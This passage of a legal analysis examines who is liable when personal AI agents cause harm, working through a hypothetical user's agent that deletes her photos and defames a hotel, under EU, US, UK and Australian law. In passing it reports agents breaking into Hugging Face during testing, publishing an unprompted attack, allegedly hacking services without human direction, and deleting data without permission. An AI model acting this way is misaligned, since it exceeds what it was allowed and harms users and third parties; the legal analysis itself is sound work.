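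That reading probably goes too far. The preamble helps courts interpret the binding articles, but those articles still require a defect. If an agent turned down the heating because the forecast was mild, and a careful person would have done the same, an unexpected frost would not prove the agent was defective. The archive is a stronger case because the provider decided in advance to let the agent delete things permanently without asking. Mara can criticise that design without showing exactly why the agent picked her photographs.

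A defect will be harder to prove if the agent has sensible safeguards and still goes wrong once in 10,000 errands. Courts will have to decide how reliable the public is entitled to expect an agent to be, and the Directive gives no figure. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that it will be difficult to decide what counts as a defect in complex systems that adapt. The natural starting point would be to compare the agent with a competent human, although that standard may be too lenient for software that repeats the same mistake in thousands of homes.

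Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) raises the question of whether the user should have given better instructions or the developer should have made the agent better at interpreting them. The answer might decide a negligence case. Under the Directive, the developer's care is mostly irrelevant, and the user's carelessness matters mainly as a reason to reduce compensation.

A manufacturer is not liable if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was in its control. This defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the manufacturer did not predict the particular mistake. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that an agent's functions can expand in ways that make harm hard for its manufacturer to foresee. But developers already know that language models misread vague requests,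 so the defence should rarely work for an accident like Mara's. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it.

Later claimants may benefit from the first successful case. A court can treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective, and everyone using the same version of an agent has essentially the same product. Frequent updates weaken this advantage, because the provider can argue that the version in the earlier case no longer exists.

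### Agents that users assemble

Suppose instead that Mara had downloaded OpenClaw, paid for access to a model and added the connectors herself. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes a product for their own use, so she might count as the manufacturer of the agent that deleted her photographs. This would not make her liable to other people under the Directive, because she did not put the agent on the market or use it commercially.

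An injured person would have few people to sue if the agent were free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, because the Directive does not apply to such software. Uploading it to a public repository does not by itself count as commercial. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software, or if it takes personal data in exchange and uses the data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

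The model developer did charge for its model, so the model is a product. But Mara would have to show that the model itself was defective, and the developer could reply that the problem came from how she had put the agent together, which is a specific defence the Directive gives component manufacturers. She would probably bear the 1,200-euro loss herself.

She would be in a much stronger legal position if a company had packaged the same free software and sold it to her as a finished agent. As the manufacturer, the company would be liable for defects even in the open-source parts, although the volunteers who wrote them would not. This is a reasonable way to protect volunteers, but two people with identical software can have very different rights depending on how they got it.

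A business, even a small one, takes on the manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies someone else's product and supplies it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) sets out the test that EU product safety guidance uses for software, which has three conditions. First, the change must alter the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate. Second, it must change the hazard or increase the risk. Third, someone must supply the modified product or put it into service. An accountant who gives a note-taking agent the ability to make payments and offers it to clients would probably meet all three. If the original provider had expected customers to add such abilities, the change might not meet the first condition, in which case the provider would remain the manufacturer.

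Januschewsky, who works in communications and builds apps with an AI coding tool, argues that the Directive matters more than the EU AI Act to small software companies. He was about to test an email app with outside users. If he supplies such an app commercially, he will be its manufacturer, no matter how much of the code an AI wrote.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the claims that product liability leaves out. It would have made it easier to sue someone whose carelessness had led an AI system to cause harm. Because it would have worked through each country's existing fault-based law, it could have helped companies as well as individuals and covered financial losses where national law already did.

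It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, sometimes before a lawsuit had begun. It would also have let courts presume that the defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. The claimant would still have had to prove the fault and show that the system's behaviour had caused the damage.

The proposal would have helped the hotel less than its supporters might suggest. A personal agent that books trips is unlikely to be high-risk, so the disclosure rule probably would not have applied. For systems that are not high-risk, a court could have applied the presumption only if it found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. Against private users such as Mara, the presumption would have applied mainly if they had interfered with how the system worked. The proposal also let each country decide whether lost bookings were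 recoverable. It might have helped the hotel against a careless agent provider, but it would not have created a new right to compensation for pure economic loss.

The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the Council, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. Nothing has replaced it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

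After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, wants a liability law that covers the testing and development of AI. The Product Liability Directive would be little help to Hugging Face, because it compensates only natural persons and Hugging Face is a company. A developer can also defend itself by proving that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service.

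## Can American and English courts hold someone liable without a special AI law?

American and English courts can in principle hold someone liable for harm from AI under existing law. But few lawsuits over such harm have reached a final judgment, and none of the leading rulings concerns an agent that did damage through another company's service.

Neither country has a counterpart to the new EU Directive, so people harmed by an agent must rely on older law, much of which judges made case by case. Mara can sue her agent provider under their contract. The hotel has no contract with any of the companies, so it would have to sue in tort. A tort claimant can argue that the agent was a defective product, that someone was careless, or that one party must answer for what another did on its behalf.

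### Software as a product

American product liability law comes mostly from the states. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) outlines the basic rule, which makes commercial sellers strictly liable, however careful they were, when a defect in a product's design, manufacture or accompanying information injures someone during a foreseeable use. A claimant who alleges a defective design usually has to show that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, or that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. A claimant who alleges a failure to warn has to identify a foreseeable danger that the seller didn't mention and show that a warning would have made a difference.

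The design test suits the case of Mara's archive fairly well, because her agent could have asked before deleting anything permanently. But she would first have difficulty showing that the agent is a product, because American courts have traditionally reserved product liability for tangible things and have often treated software as a service or as information.

The best-known ruling the other way is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the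 conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component supplier.

The ruling is well known but has limited authority. Judge Conway decided only that the claims could go ahead, and she refused a request to send the issue to an appeals court early, according to the National Law Review. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, before any jury had decided whether the app was defective. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

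The next test will probably come from San Francisco, where the Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026 (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). In one of them, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). The coordination order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) also names First County Bank as a plaintiff. The bank represents the estate of a woman killed by her son, and alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Like Mara's hotel, the woman was an affected third party, though she suffered far worse harm. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) described the families as still finding out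 whether the law can hold the company responsible.

Judge Conway's distinction between an app's design and its expression should help people harmed by agents. Deleting a photo archive isn't expression, so a provider would struggle to defend it as free speech. That defense would be easier to make for the post about the hotel, because a post is expression. Her treatment of Google could also help a claimant hold the developer of the model inside an agent liable.

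The kind of loss is a bigger obstacle. Garcia sued over a death, but American product liability rarely covers pure economic loss, so Mara's ticket and the hotel's bookings would probably fall outside it, as they do under the EU Directive. The court in Garcia's case also had no reason to consider an outside service, because the conversations took place in Character.AI's own app. If Mara sued over her archive, the agent provider could argue that the storage company should have allowed her to undo the deletion.

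Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, defended the product approach in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), before the Garcia ruling. She took medical devices as her model. A regulator examines a device before it goes on sale, and later lawsuits reveal dangers that the regulator missed. She thinks this combination suits AI because AI can change after approval. It would suit agents for the same reason, but they face only the lawsuits, because no American regulator approves a personal agent before people start using it.

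### Carelessness and foreseeable harm

A claimant can sue for negligence whether or not software is a product. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused reasonably foreseeable harm. The defendant could be the model developer, the agent provider, the connector's maker or Mara.

Courts generally ask whether somebody could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, so harm can be foreseeable even if nobody chose the agent's steps in advance. A provider that lets software delete files can foresee that it will delete the wrong ones, and could hardly deny this after the PocketOS accident. An unprompted public attack by an agent was harder to foresee before the agent MJ Rathbun published one in February 2026. Each well-publicised incident makes it harder for later defendants to argue that they could not have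 foreseen similar harm.

OpenAI has relied on foreseeability in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That defence is appealing partly because a person decided to commit the crime. It would be weaker in Mara's case, where no person decided to delete the photographs. The model developer would have a stronger defence if it argued that the agent provider's choices, such as allowing deletion without approval, were the real cause.

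Failure to take care can be harder to prove than foreseeability. An article in Noema argues that AI developers are liable in practice only if they omitted a well-established precaution and the claimant can prove that it would have prevented the injury. A confirmation prompt is such a precaution. But suppose an agent asks for confirmation only before deletions, and it moves the photographs to a temporary folder that the storage company empties every night. If the provider had tested its agent as thoroughly as its competitors test theirs, a court might find that it had been careful enough, and Mara would recover nothing in negligence.

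The hotel would also struggle to sue in negligence, because negligence law in both countries usually excludes pure economic loss. Defamation is its more natural claim, leaving aside the American immunity for online content. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. That reasoning gives an agent provider less protection, because people who read the post about the hotel saw it under Mara's name, without any warning that a machine had written it.

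### California's bar on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant, so in Mara's case it would apply to each of the four companies and to Mara herself.

Under AB 316, the provider can't argue that it escapes liability because the agent chose to delete the photographs. But the law does not create a new claim or make anyone automatically liable. Defendants keep their other defences, and they can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The provider can therefore argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to delete the photographs, and a jury may see little difference between the two arguments.

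The law also leaves a gap when a provider blames another company's sub-agent. The provider may argue that the sub-agent's maker was at fault if it can show that the maker skipped basic testing. But if the maker did nothing wrong and the sub-agent merely made a strange choice, the provider seems to be blaming the machine again. AB 316 doesn't settle whether the provider "used" a sub-agent that its own software picked, though a natural reading is that it did.

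A California lawsuit from November 2026 concerns agents acting on outside services more directly than the chatbot cases do. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Public Citizen and three other organisations accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of losing control of their systems. In claims that no court has tested, they allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, all without human direction.

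The plaintiffs are suing the developers directly, so they don't face Mara's problem of choosing among suppliers. But private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property, and the library, the database and the police are not among those suing. Their absence also makes it uncertain whether AB 316 would apply, since it concerns harm to the plaintiff. The organisations want a court order against the companies, not compensation, so even if they won completely, the services that the agents affected would receive no money.

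### Agents in the legal sense

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and is subject to the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense.

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. *Insuring emerging risks* suggests that courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents acting for their designers or users. Courts would first have to decide what it means for software to be careless, since employer liability depends on the employee having committed a wrong. They would also have to decide whether the designer or the user counts as the employer. If they chose the user, Mara would owe the hotel 5,000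 euros even if she had done nothing unreasonable.

*Mobley v. Workday* avoids the difficulty because the alleged agent is a company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could plausibly be such an agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) called the decision a landmark.

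Judge Lin stressed that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". In May 2025 she let Mobley's age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications during the period.

*Mobley v. Workday* remains undecided. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (Bussing) concludes that an order of March 2026 changed very little, despite excited reports. On 22 June, Judge Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law to continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from that state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In July, when *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) advised employers on how to prepare,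 the courts had still not ruled on whether a vendor is liable.

Control is the most contested part of the theory. The employers can't see Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run, so it is odd to say they control Workday. Chang (2026) answers in *Algorithm as Agent* that a principal needs only the right to control its agent, even if it seldom uses that right. An employer can cancel the contract, change or disable features, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. Chang also thinks the theory will survive the Supreme Court's 2024 decision that judges need not defer to regulators' readings of unclear statutes, because the word "agent" had an ordinary legal meaning before any regulator interpreted it.

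Chang would distinguish vendors by how much their software influences the decision, separating a company that ranks applicants from one that merely supplies a database. By that test, the provider of Mara's agent resembles Workday, while the maker of a connector that passes on instructions resembles the database company.

The comparison helps most where a statute expressly covers agents. If a landlord's or employer's AI agent discriminated on several outside websites, for example, its provider might be liable alongside the customer. The hotel has no such statute to rely on. It could try to show that the agent provider was Mara's legal agent, and she had some control because she could have stopped the errand or withdrawn access. But employer liability requires a right to control how the work is done, which most users don't have. The hotel would do better to sue the provider for its own carelessness,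 which doesn't require agency law.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI. The nearest thing to an authoritative answer is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, a leading judge. The final version replaced the January 2026 draft on 7 July, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement doesn't bind judges, but Whittaker, who served on the expert group behind it, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the UKJT's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

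The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) concluded that existing English law can deal with most accidental harm from AI. Contracts will usually decide who pays within the supply chain, and negligence will apply where there is no contract. Nobody can be vicariously liable for AI, because it isn't a legal person, but an employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

Only a few organisations owe duties they can't pass to anyone else. A hospital whose diagnostic tool harms a patient may be liable even if it took every reasonable step and another company caused the fault. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law*, explain that the hospital would then have to recover the money from the developer. These duties resemble the consumer law rule for a shop's own agent, but no English court has placed one on a provider of personal agents.

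Product liability is narrower in England than in the EU or under the Garcia court's ruling. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI inside a physical product, such as a robot, but probably not software on its own. If it doesn't cover software, Mara's archive claim would fail at the first step. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the Act.

According to the UKJT, a developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable in negligence for uses it could not foresee, whereas a company that builds a tool for one task is more exposed. Personal agents fall between the two because they can do a wide range of tasks, but their providers advertise them for particular errands such as booking trips. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that a provider is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it regularly issues safety updates. That could discourage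 updates, though a company that knows of a danger and does nothing about it takes a larger risk.

The UKJT was bolder about AI that acts on its own. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its view that liability of "a developer and/or deployer" is "highly likely" unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The result is much the same as under AB 316, though the legal route differs. But "and/or" leaves open which of them should pay, and Mara is the deployer in Mara's case. A&O Shearman reports that the UKJT also accepted that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable without developing the law further. The UKJT's general confidence therefore applies least to agents that work across many services.

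Proof may be less of an obstacle than claimants fear. If nobody can explain the harm because a company failed to keep records, a court can interpret the remaining evidence in the claimant's favour. Experts can also rerun a system with different inputs or safeguards to see whether the result changes.

The final statement added a rule for harm with several causes, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes this as one of the main changes from the draft. Suppose two waste plants, one run by people and the other by AI, carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river, and only the combined amount is enough to cause damage. Each can be liable for materially contributing to the damage. The rule could help a claimant if the makers of two agents were both careless. It would not help Mara if her ticket went wrong because two agents read the same date differently, unless a court thought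 somebody should have specified the date format.

The revised section on defamation is the most useful part for the hotel. A person counts as a publisher if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Mara never saw the post, and neither she nor her provider set out to publish anything about hotels, so both could deny doing either. That may change once the hotel complains. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that even a model developer might count as a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication, and an agent provider that can have the post removed has at least as much ability. English law also requires a business to show serious financial loss, and it is unclear whether a judge would consider 5,000 euros serious for a small hotel.

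### How much tort law would have to change

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) agrees with the UKJT that the law needs adjusting, not replacing. He thinks scholars exaggerate AI's novelty when they say it makes the rules on causation unworkable. Courts already decide medical cases in which nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have saved the patient. He recommends specific changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would mean claimants no longer had to propose a better design. He also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an agent from those who have no say in its use, which matches the difference between Mara and the hotel.

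His medical comparison is persuasive about uncertainty but less so about identifying the source of the harm, because a patient usually knows which hospital treated her, whereas Mara's hotel might not know whether the accusation came from a model, a connector or a sub-agent. The training data that Herbosch wants to examine also belongs to a company the hotel may never have heard of. Charlotte Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, is more pessimistic, for related reasons. She argues that contracts limiting liability distance AI companies from the harm, obscure where the problem began and make claimants less likely to recover compensation.

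Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to strict liability for companies that develop general-purpose models, because negligence is flexible enough for a technology with thousands of uses and takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. Product liability fits poorly when a developer gives its model away or uses it only internally, as OpenAI was using its models when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

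He would change negligence law in two ways. Developers would owe a duty of care over economic or emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Someone harmed by such behaviour, or by a model's clear failure to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect, could also take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The false accusation would probably qualify under both changes, so the hotel might recover its lost bookings. Deleting the archive resembles destroying someone's property. The wrong ticket looks more like an ordinary slip, and Mara would still have to rely on her contract.

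This largely answers the objection in Noema, because the claimant would not have to name the precaution that the developer missed. The claimant would still have to identify the developer and show that the model misbehaved, rather than the agent provider's software or a sub-agent. This is manageable for a branded agent from a well-known company, since the claimant can sue the provider and demand its records. Scott Shambaugh could not have done that, because MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous.

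Ramakrishnan also warns against relying on lawsuits alone. A developer that investigates how its models fail creates evidence for future claimants, so liability gives it a reason not to investigate, or not to publish what it finds. An agent provider likewise has a reason to record less of each errand. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government, or independent experts with official powers, must check that developers investigate and reduce the risks before anyone is hurt.

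## Does online safety law cover an agent that posts and searches on other companies' services?

Online safety law already does for websites and apps roughly what Ramakrishnan wants for AI developers. A regulator checks that companies look for risks and reduce them before anyone is hurt. This law also seems closest to the case of the hotel, which lost bookings because people read a post. But its duties fall on particular kinds of service, including search engines and platforms where people share posts, and a company that supplies an agent to use both may have no duties under it.

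### The two kinds of service in British law

The United Kingdom's *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a "user-to-user service" as an internet service on which one user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared there. A service qualifies if it makes such sharing possible, however little of its content comes from users. A "search service" is an internet service that is or includes a search engine. Under section 229, a search engine may search some or all websites or databases, but a tool that searches only one does not count.

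The Act applies to a foreign company's service if the service has a significant number of British users, targets the British market, or poses a material risk of significant harm to individuals in the UK. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act.

These definitions leave out some AI products. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act does not cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. In early 2026, this limit restricted Ofcom's investigation of the social media platform X over sexualised images made by Grok, an AI chatbot. Ofcom could examine how X dealt with the risk of users seeing illegal images, but not how the separate Grok service created them.

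### Agents that search

An agent that searches several websites for its user could count as a search service. The DRCF gave the example of a shopping assistant that a retailer designed to help customers with its own catalogue. If the assistant also collected prices from rival shops, it might count as including a search engine. The provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk of users encountering illegal content, such as fraud, and of children encountering harmful content. The DRCF said this depends on the facts of each case. Ashurst's *DRCF*, a law firm's note on the paper, advises companies to check their position before they launch comparison tools, research assistants or switching services.

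Mara's agent presumably compared flights on more than one site, so its provider may count as a search engine provider. But the Act's search duties concern search results, which it defines as content presented to a user in response to a request. Suppose one agent lists five flights and lets Mara choose, while another picks a flight, pays for it and shows her only a receipt. Only the first has shown her search results. The second agent's provider therefore has the better argument that it isn't running a search engine, even though a fake ticket site is more dangerous to its users, who never see the site before their money goes there.

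Ofcom could reply that a tool enables a person to search even if she doesn't look at the results. That would be the more sensible reading, though no court has adopted it. Even under that reading, the provider's duties would cover only illegal content and content harmful to children, so they would not apply to an accurate listing for a flight on the wrong day.

### Agents that post

The *Online Safety Act 2023* deals more directly with agents that post on someone else's platform. Under section 55, content counts as a user's if they share it through "software or an automated tool applied by the user". A bot itself also counts as a user if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and the platform's provider does not control it.

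Mara could argue that she applied her agent to her trip and her accounts, not to the hotel. That would make little difference to the platform's duties, because an agent that can read and answer other people's posts would probably be a user itself. Ofcom also says that the same rules apply to AI-generated content shared by users as to content made by people.

Reed and colleagues are less sure that the Act covers such agents. They imagine a company that tells an agent to promote its business. The agent decides what to post and prompts the platform's own AI to create it, and they question whether that content is user-generated. Section 55 removes most of this doubt, because the company applied the agent that did the prompting. Section 236 adds that users' content still counts as theirs when the platform's own algorithm publishes or displays it.

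However, being a user doesn't bring any duties. The bot rule requires platforms to take account of what bots post, but it requires nothing of Mara or the company that built her agent.

The Act also excludes emails, text messages, and comments or reviews on content that the service itself has published. If Mara's agent had emailed the accusation to 300 travel agents, or posted it in the comments under a travel magazine's article, the Act's duties would not have applied.

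Illegal content, which means content that amounts to certain criminal offences, raises a further difficulty because many offences require a state of mind, such as dishonesty. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* points out that a bot's content can be illegal under the Act, but concludes that the Act does not expressly settle whose state of mind counts. However, section 192 requires a platform deciding what to remove to consider the state of mind of the person who "may be assumed to control the bot", or of the actual controller if the platform knows who that is.

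Judging a post by the intent of an assumed controller works for a spam bot, whose controller obviously wants to send spam, but it works badly for an agent that has gone wrong. If an agent posts a threat without being told to, the platform may judge the post illegal on the assumption that a controller meant it, then have to reverse that judgment on learning that the real controller was asleep and so could not have intended it.

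### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers close the gap for chatbots. The *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the government's explanation to Parliament, describes the target as generative AI services that answer only from their underlying model and don't let users share content. Ministers could give the providers duties similar to those of platforms and search engines, and could exempt some services.

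The power is wide enough to include agents. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) explains that it covers "AI services", meaning internet services that can produce AI-generated content. Almost any agent that writes text fits that definition. But the law firm stresses that the new Act only lays the groundwork. The amendments impose no duties on agent providers until ministers make regulations.

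On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) lists "tools that act on a user's behalf" among the services the consultation covers. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. A company that broke the resulting duties could be fined £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

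Ministers can use the power only against illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", which include terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud. These offences do not include mistakes such as deleting an archive or booking the wrong flight.

Whether the regulations cover what agents do on other companies' services will depend largely on their wording. One passage of the memorandum refers to offences committed or facilitated "on their services", meaning the AI providers' own, while another refers more broadly to the use of AI services for such offences. If a criminal had a personal agent place 500 fake flat listings on other companies' websites, the agent's provider could argue under the narrower wording that the fraud happened elsewhere. Under the broader wording, British online safety law would require the provider to assess and reduce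 that risk, even though it did not run the websites.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also assigns duties by type of service, but it defines the types differently. A hosting service stores information provided by a user at that user's request. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads the information to the public. An online search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject. The EU's definition of a search engine is narrower than the British one, so an agent that checks 20 airlines' sites is not a search engine in the EU, even if it is one in the United Kingdom.

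ChatGPT comes closer to being covered because it can search the whole web. The DSA imposes its strictest duties on platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, and in early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. Designation would require OpenAI to examine the risks its search service creates for society. It would do less about an agent that leaves the search page to post on a review site, because the agent is only a visitor there.

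Reed and colleagues think the DSA is hard to apply to generated content. They cite an argument by Hacker, Engel and Mauer that when someone prompts a platform's own AI tool, the user and the platform provide the result together, so the law does not cover it. That argument could apply to images that Grok makes on X, but not to Mara's agent, which brought a finished text from outside. Reed and colleagues also doubt whether a person scrolling through an endless feed has "requested" what appears. But the request in the DSA's definition is the uploader's request to store the information, so the reader's behaviour should not affect whether the law applies.

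Unlike the British Act, the DSA has no rule that treats bots as users. A "recipient of the service" must be a natural or legal person, so on the hotel review site the recipient is Mara.

### Australia's codes and proposed duty of care

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 leaves fewer services out, because it has a residual category, "designated internet services", for those that fit none of its narrower ones. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, administers the code for this category. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) examined how the code applies to companion chatbots, which are built for lasting social or emotional relationships with their users. They compared it with laws in New York and California and with OpenAI's own safety measures. They judged it strong on limiting exposure to harmful material and very strong on accountability,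 but thought it should do more about harmful relationships between chatbots and their users.

An agent provider would probably fall into the residual category too, so being neither a platform nor a search engine would not exempt it from Australian law. But the code mainly covers the material that people, especially children, can reach through a service, and little of it applies to a company whose agent harms a stranger's business elsewhere.

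The Australian government announced in November 2024 that it would legislate for a broader "digital duty of care". Fraser and colleagues also want an open-ended duty, because rules aimed at listed harms do not address the power that companies gain over people who confide in their chatbots. Such a duty would also suit agents, because lawmakers can't list everything an agent might do. It would help the hotel only if agent providers owed care to people who had never used their products. Fraser and colleagues focus on users, so their version would probably not help.

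The eSafety Commissioner can already order the removal of seriously abusive material aimed at an Australian adult. The test is whether an ordinary reasonable person would conclude that someone probably intended serious harm, which is useful if nobody can find out what an agent's operator actually intended. But the scheme protects only individuals, so it doesn't cover material aimed at a business such as a hotel.

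### Section 230

American federal law, by contrast, mostly protects online services from lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that came from "another information content provider". Since *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997, courts have generally applied this protection even when a platform knew about a defamatory post and left it up.

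The agent provider's position is much weaker. An information content provider is any person or entity responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. Software is neither a person nor an entity, so the accusation must have come from Mara, the agent provider, another supplier in the chain, or some combination of them. The agent provider could argue that the agent was Mara's tool, citing the Ninth Circuit's ruling that a user of Perplexity's assistant is the one who accesses Amazon. But that ruling was about hacking law, and Mara wrote none of the post.

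During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content. The Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on the point. His suggestion seems right for Mara's agent, which wrote a new accusation instead of passing on somebody else's.

Mara may be better protected than the company that sold her the agent. Section 230 covers users as well as providers, and California's Supreme Court held in 2006 that it protected a woman who reposted another person's article. Mara could argue that she is also being sued over words someone else created.

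### Moltbook

Most of these laws assume that people will read what appears on a platform. In January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents were meant to post while humans watched. It soon claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned them and that the site had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI or to a person running a script. Meta bought Moltbook in March.

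British law probably covers a site like Moltbook, where only bots post. The site's lawyers could argue that it has no users and so is not a user-to-user service. The rule that treats bots as users is in Part 3 of the Online Safety Act, which sets out the duties, and Part 2, which defines a user-to-user service, does not repeat it. The argument should fail for Moltbook, because people had signed their agents up and other people could read the posts. The duties would fall on the company that controlled who could use the site.

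A site that admitted only agents would be a harder case. Suppose someone posts an offer of half-price flights there, written to make agents pay a fake airline, and 400 owners lose money without any person having seen the post. The platform's duty to prevent individuals from encountering illegal content does not cover this scam, because no individual encountered it. But platforms also have a duty to reduce the risk of criminals using them to commit priority offences, which include fraud, and the Fraud Act 2006 treats a lie submitted to a machine as a false representation. So if the Online Safety Act covered the site, its operator would have to deal with the scam.

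Online safety law would not cover a less dramatic harm. The agents might repeat to one another that a small hotel cheats its guests, and then stop booking rooms there. Nobody would have committed an offence or read the agents' messages, and the hotel would notice only that it had fewer guests.

### When an AI does the moderating

Schlicht also left much of Moltbook's moderation to his own AI agent, Clawd Clawderberg, which deleted spam and restricted abusive accounts. He told NBC News that he had given it the ability to do this and did not know exactly what it was doing.

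Part 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* imposes "duties of care" on platforms, and Reed and colleagues describe the DSA's main duties in similar terms. The regulator asks whether the platform identified foreseeable risks, took proportionate measures against them, and adapted those measures over time. If platforms instead had an outcome duty to keep illegal posts off their sites, it would not matter whether a person or an AI had missed one.

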